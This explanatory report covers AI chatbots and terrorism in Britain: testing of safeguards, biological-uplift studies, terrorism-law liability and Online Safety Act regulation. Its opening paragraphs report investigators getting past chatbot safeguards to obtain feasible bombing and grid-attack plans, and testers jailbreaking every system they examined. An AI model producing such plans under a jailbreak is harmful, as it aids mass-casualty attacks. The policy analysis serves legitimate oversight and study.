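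The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) ran the newest official test, covertly testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. It published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* on 18 November 2026. Two of the chatbots gave investigators information for a mass-casualty bombing and two for an attack on the electricity grid, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO judged the plans feasible. Each included specific targets and timings, and took less than 12 hours to produce once the investigators had got past the safeguards. Company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety.

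Professional investigators with a working day to spend are not typical users, and their speed doesn't show how much AI helped unless it is compared with the time they would have needed with a search engine. Still, McCallum's 2023 warning against relying on safeguards has held up well. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the institute's testers found jailbreaks for every system they examined. It also says jailbreaking is getting harder. For biological misuse, the time the institute's experts needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Safeguards that take hours to break might well stop an impulsive teenager while only delaying a patient group.

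### Drones

McCallum said that AI-enabled drones add "a new twist" but gave no example. Terrorists have used ordinary drones for about a decade. Islamic State dropped small munitions from shop-bought drones in Iraq and Syria, and the Coventry man whom McCallum cited in 2024 had designed a drone for the group. AI can keep a drone heading for its target after jamming has cut the link to its operator, and both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones that can do this to some extent.

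No terrorist attack with an AI-guided drone appears to be on the public record. The worry is reasonable given how quickly Islamic State took up commercial drones, but McCallum did not say whether MI5 had seen anyone try such an attack.

### Biological weapons

McCallum's warnings about biological weapons and about less sophisticated actors gaining capability both raise the question of whether AI can substitute for expertise or only add to it.

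Filippa Lentzos of King's College London takes the second view. She told the Guardian that states and well-resourced groups are the more immediate concern, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there", as Constantin reported. She said information is only part of the problem, and that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain big barriers. Pool Re similarly gave only a "remote chance" that any terrorist could currently carry out a sophisticated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack in Britain, because the agents are hard to acquire, produce and deliver.

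Tom Inglesby, who directs the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, has put more weight on acting early. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), which he wrote with Doni Bloomfield, Jaspreet Pannu and others for the journal Science, argued that voluntary commitments by developers were not enough and that governments should require tests of advanced biological models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences. This is compatible with much of what Lentzos says. Even if nearly everyone who tried to make such a weapon would fail, a government might reasonably demand tests because a single success could start a pandemic.

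The best direct evidence on beginners is a randomised trial by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together modelled making a virus in a laboratory. One group could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

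That result supports Lentzos, though less strongly than it appears to. The trial had only nine successes, too few to detect a modest benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Nine beginners also finished the core tasks within weeks, with or without AI, but they were given a working laboratory and supplies, which a terrorist would have to obtain without attracting attention.

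AI makes a much bigger difference to written plans. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a small trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and those who also had the model averaged 63 percent. The AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that access to AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. Hong's trial suggests that much of this advantage disappears in the laboratory, where people contaminate samples and misread instructions.

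However, the institute also reported that models had overtaken PhD-level experts at advising on experiments that go wrong. Troubleshooting is a large part of the know-how that Lentzos counts as a barrier, and scientists traditionally learn it from one another. A beginner who can photograph a failed experiment and get expert advice has some of the help a supervisor would give. The models in Hong's trial are more than a year old, and developers have released much stronger ones since. It is unclear whether anyone has published a repeat of the trial with models from 2026. Without one, the trial's nearly equal results are weak grounds for dismissing McCallum's worry.

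Specialists are making faster progress with AI than beginners. Scientists have recently used AI to produce novel viruses, and Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon. These scientists already have training and a laboratory, so their work is more relevant to Lentzos's concern about capable groups and states than to McCallum's about unsophisticated ones.

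Kaelber (2026) reports in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their country while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. A terrorist might hide their location, but so might a legitimate researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Telling them apart would require identifying the users, which is a job for an intelligence service.

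## CONTEST and the British argument over regulating AI chatbots

MI5 does its counter-terrorism work within CONTEST, the government's strategy against terrorism since 2003. The Home Office's *CONTEST 2023 Factsheet* (2023) describes the version of 18 July 2023 as the fourth. The strategy's aim is to reduce the risk from terrorism so that people can go about their lives "freely and with confidence".

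CONTEST has four strands. Prevent tries to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. Pursue tries to stop attacks through investigation, arrest and prosecution. Protect makes targets harder to attack, for instance with barriers outside a stadium. Prepare limits the harm if an attack happens. MI5 works mainly in Pursue. It also contributes to Protect through the National Protective Security Authority, a part of MI5 that advises organisations on guarding their sites. The Home Office leads Prevent, which relies heavily on councils, schools and the police.

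### What the strategy foresaw

The 2023 CONTEST strategy says of AI that "terrorists are likely to exploit the technology". This was a firmer prediction than McCallum's warning three months later that AI could help terrorists. His later statements suggest the strategy was right that terrorists would try to exploit AI. The UK government's *Counter terrorism strategy CONTEST 2023 Leaflet* (2023) adds that terrorists use technology in general to "hide their networks, spread their propaganda and enable their attacks".

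Holly Lynch, then Labour's security spokeswoman, quoted the prediction about AI in the House of Commons and complained that "concrete measures are woefully lacking", according to Parallel Parliament's *Contest* (2023). She wanted new offences for training chatbots to radicalise people. Labour chose a different remedy after it came to power a year later.

Propaganda and radicalisation fall mostly under CONTEST's Prevent strand, though Pursue applies when someone breaks the law by making or sharing the material. Pursue also covers attack planning. Protect matters for reconnaissance, because a guard may notice a stranger photographing the entrances even if the plan began with a chatbot. Prepare would matter most after a biological attack, when hospitals would need drugs and protective equipment. But none of the strands gives MI5 or the police control over how a company designs its chatbot. Ofcom,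 the communications regulator, has some power over that under online safety law.

The government does not appear to have replaced the 2023 strategy by early December 2026, though parts of it are dated. The UK government's *CONTEST 2023* (2023) says that success against the most serious terrorist threats had freed resources for other dangers, but in 2026 the threat level was SEVERE. In July 2026 the Home Office set up a taskforce to strengthen Prevent, following a report on the Southport murders and the killing of the MP Sir David Amess, according to Civil Service World's *Home Office creates cross-government taskforce to bolster Prevent programme* (2026).

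### Who commits an offence when a chatbot urges an attack?

Suppose a man in Leeds asks a companion bot what it thinks of a recent terrorist attack, and the bot calls the attacker a hero and tells the man to do the same.

The man has probably committed no offence. Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to publish a statement that encourages terrorism, including one that glorifies a past attack as an example to follow. The publisher must intend to encourage terrorism or be reckless about doing so, and the maximum sentence is 15 years. The man has published nothing. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information useful to a terrorist, or to view it online, but the courts have read this as meaning practical help, which praise for an attacker does not provide. He would be at greater legal risk if he posted the bot's answer approvingly on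 social media. If he began to prepare an attack, he would commit an offence under section 5 of the 2006 Act, wherever he got the idea.

The designer might be a hobbyist who wrote a few lines telling the bot to speak as an Islamic State commander. If the bot's public profile praises the group, publishing it may have been an offence. The bot's later words are harder to attribute to anyone, because the designer did not write them and may never have read them. Prosecutors might have a stronger case under section 2 of the 2006 Act, which covers providing a service that lets other people read a terrorist publication. They would still have to persuade a court that an answer generated on the spot counts as a publication, and then prove intent or recklessness. A designer who instructed the bot to urge attacks would be at real risk of conviction, but one who built it as a joke, without realising what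 it might say, would have a plausible defence.

A company can commit these offences too, but generally someone in it must have the guilty mind. Since 29 June 2026, under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a company commits an offence when a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. A similar rule previously applied only to economic crimes. A manager who has never heard of the conversation in Leeds has no guilty mind to attribute to the company, but one who reads repeated complaints that a bot is urging murder and leaves it running may well be reckless.

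Under section 3 of the Terrorism Act 2006, police can order a website to take down unlawful terrorist material within two working days. A site that ignores the notice can lose the defence that it did not endorse the material. These notices work better for a video than for a chatbot, which can give the next user the same message in different words.

A chatbot can therefore produce a statement that would be a crime if a person posted it, without anyone having committed an offence. "Only human beings can commit terrorism offences," Jonathan Hall wrote in the Telegraph in January 2024, as The Independent reported, and he added that it was hard to identify anyone legally responsible for a chatbot's output. Responsibility is harder to assign for general-purpose chatbots, which nobody designed to praise terrorism, than for bots built to do so, although no British court appears to have tested the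 point.

### Hall's classification and his proposed offence

*The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) sorted the potential terrorist harm from generative AI into seven categories and considered whether existing law was adequate for each. The categories include propaganda, attack planning and "chatbot radicalisation", which Hall regarded as the hardest to deal with. He also included disinformation that might trigger terrorist violence, which McCallum has not listed among terrorists' uses of AI.

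Hall suggested a ban on creating or possessing computer programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred, according to John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*. Because the offence would be making or keeping the program, prosecutors would not have to decide who was responsible for a particular sentence it produced, but they would have to prove what the program was for. That might be easy if someone had trained a model on racist manifestos and named it after a mass murderer. It would be much harder with an ordinary model that produces racist abuse only when a user asks for it in a particular way.

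Parliament has since used this approach for other kinds of program. The Crime and Policing Act created offences of making, possessing or supplying AI tools for generating child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images (Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability*, 2026). Osborne Clarke lists no equivalent offence for terrorism or racial hatred. Parliament is therefore willing to criminalise some software. A better objection to Hall's idea is that a program designed to stir up hatred is harder to define than an abusive image, and political speech can come close to stirring up hatred.

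Ministers preferred to put duties on companies. On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the government would probably oppose the change in the Commons because it wanted to extend the Online Safety Act instead. The Lords' proposal seems to have failed, since the finished Act, according to Osborne Clarke, only lays the groundwork for regulating chatbots. Hall left his post in November 2026, and the Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026) names Rupert Jones, a former judge, as his successor. Jones will now decide whether to press for the new offence.

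### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can penalise a company for poor precautions even if nobody there has committed a crime. Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for MPs, that companies must reduce the risk of people using their services for illegal activity and must remove illegal content. They must also take proactive measures against "priority offences", which include terrorism. These duties have been in force since March 2025, and fines can reach 10 percent of a company's global revenue.

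Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for social media and search engines, before most people had used a chatbot. In November 2024 Ofcom published an open letter explaining how the Act applied to generative AI. A site where users create chatbots and share them with one another counts as a user-to-user service, like a social network. Character.AI, where Hall talked to a chatbot posing as an Islamic State recruiter, fits this description. An AI tool that searches several websites or databases counts as a search service.

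According to Osborne Clarke, a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the bot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it does not generate pornography. The law firm CMS pointed out that the Act may therefore not cover Replika, the app Chail used. A general chatbot could move in and out of the Act's scope depending on its features, because searching the web makes it resemble a search service. A chatbot that answers only from its training might still give much the same reply to a question about a terrorist attack.

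The problem of intent remains even for chatbots that the Act covers. Content is illegal only if it amounts to an offence, and section 192 requires a provider to consider every element of the offence, including the state of mind. When a bot generates the content, the relevant state of mind is that of whoever can be assumed to control the bot. If that person neither intended nor foresaw that the bot would praise terrorism, the provider may conclude that the content is lawful. This helps explain why Hall complained in 2024 that the Act was "unsuited to sophisticated and generative AI".

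### What changed in 2026

In February 2026 the UK government promised to make all AI chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, gave ministers the power to impose those duties through regulations but did not impose them itself. Section 248 created this power by adding section 216A to the Online Safety Act.

The power covers the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. The second risk matters for attack planning because a chatbot's answer about a building's entrances may be legal content even though a user could use it to commit a crime. Ministers can let Ofcom fine AI companies, and can extend Ofcom's power to issue notices about terrorist content so that it covers AI services. They can also amend the Act's definitions, which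 might let them address the problem of users' intent.

The power does not obviously cover a chatbot that befriends a lonely teenager and agrees with his contempt for immigrants, as long as the conversation involves no crime. That limit may be right in a free country, but it excludes some of the conversations that raise the most concern about radicalisation.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
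|---|---|
| Illegal content duties for user-to-user and search services | In force since March 2025 |
| Ministers' power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services | In force since 29 April 2026 |
| Regulations using that power | Apparently none yet; ministers owe Parliament a progress report by 31 December unless they lay a draft first |
| Company liability for any offence by a senior manager | In force since 29 June 2026 |
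| Offence of making or possessing programs designed to stir up hatred | Hall's proposal only |
| Chatbot restrictions for under-18s | Announced, with regulations still to come |
| New Ofcom codes on illegal content | Before Parliament since 16 November 2026 |

The planned restrictions for children have little to do with terrorism. The science and technology department's *Growing up in the online world* (DSIT, 2026) says chatbots will have to keep sexually explicit and sexual role-playing features away from under-18s. In July the government added mandatory breaks for users under 18, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026). A break might help a child who has been talking to an extremist bot all night, but the rule would not have applied to Chail, who was 19. The culture department's *Fact sheet* (DCMS, 2026) says ministers will lay the first child-safety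 regulations before the end of the year and the changes should take effect in spring 2027.

The new Ofcom codes mainly concern sites where users share content with each other. Murray (2026) told Parliament in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* that the codes would strengthen protection against terrorism and child abuse, partly by removing illegal content from the feeds that platforms recommend to children. That could help with terrorist videos but not with the "edgier" political posts that one of Hall's young prisoners described, which may well have been legal.

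### The case against tighter rules

Opponents of new offences can argue that the existing ones already catch the people who matter. The courts convicted Chail and the Merseyside teenager without any law on chatbots, and no British prosecution is publicly known to have failed because a chatbot supplied the words. This is a good argument against hurriedly creating a broad new offence, but a weaker one against imposing duties on companies. Prosecutors act after a crime and need a suspect they can reach, whereas a company can be made to test a chatbot before anybody uses it. The absence of known failures may also mean only that the police found nobody to charge.

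Free speech is a more serious difficulty. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) lists complaints about the existing Act, including its unclear scope, a built-in tendency to remove too much, and damage to privacy. A chatbot company facing a very large fine has similar reasons to be overcautious, and could refuse to discuss Islamic State at all. That would inconvenience students, journalists and the moderators who try to recognise the group's propaganda. Blocking a chatbot's answer can deprive people of lawful information, although it does not silence them as deleting their posts does.

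The rules could protect research and still require companies to address terrorism. Regulations could require companies to test for particular failures, such as a chatbot urging a user to attack somebody, without regulating how chatbots answer questions about history and politics. If Parliament made it an offence to possess hateful software, it could give academics and journalists a defence of reasonable excuse, as section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 does. Without such a defence, a researcher who kept an extremist model to study it might break the law.

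Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, accepted that fast-moving technology might justify ministers' new power, but he worries about how they will use it and found the safeguards insufficient. His *Round 2* (2026) points out that each House will get a single vote on the regulations and cannot amend them. Hall thought the power wide enough for ministers to create new criminal offences, and asked Parliament to rule that out. The final text of section 216A contains no such exclusion. The only part of the Online Safety Act that it expressly excludes from the power is section 234, on the meaning of "harm".

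Duties on companies would not cover a model running on somebody's own laptop, because Section 216A defines an AI service as an internet service that can generate content. A determined plotter could therefore avoid regulated chatbots by downloading a model with its safeguards removed, like the two that Tech Against Terrorism tested. The duties would still cover companies that run open models for customers online, and many people will use whatever app is already on their phone. Hall's proposed offence could cover someone with a model on a laptop, because it would apply to the person who made or kept the program. But the police would have to find the laptop first, and his proposal covers programs designed to stir up hatred, not an uncensored general model that also explains explosives.

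Enforcement is uncertain even for companies that run online services. Hall warned that Ofcom might not notice when a service ignores the rules, might be unwilling to investigate, and would need time to get results. Smith adds that American politicians already accuse Britain of regulating beyond its borders. American companies make most of the best-known chatbots, so that dispute is likely to grow if ministers use the new power.

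### What MI5 has asked for

McCallum's warnings about weak guardrails imply that he wants governments to act, but in his published or reported statements he has not endorsed section 216A, Hall's offence or any other particular law. This is unsurprising, since MI5 answers to ministers and campaigning for a clause in a bill would be political.

MI5 would probably gain most from a rule that made AI companies report suspected plots. Section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000 already makes it a crime to withhold information that a person knows or believes might help prevent a terrorist attack. An employee who reads an obvious plot in a chat log and doesn't report it could be breaking this law, though British prosecutors would struggle to prosecute one who works in California. The section does not require companies to look for plots, and staff who never read the conversations have nothing to report.

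Section 216A specifically allows ministers to make AI companies report child sexual abuse material. It mentions no matching duty for terrorism, although its general wording might be broad enough to allow one. Such a duty would help investigators in cases like Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI did not alert the police. But companies would also search many innocent people's private conversations and give MI5 more fragmentary leads to sift. McCallum has not said publicly whether he would want such a duty.
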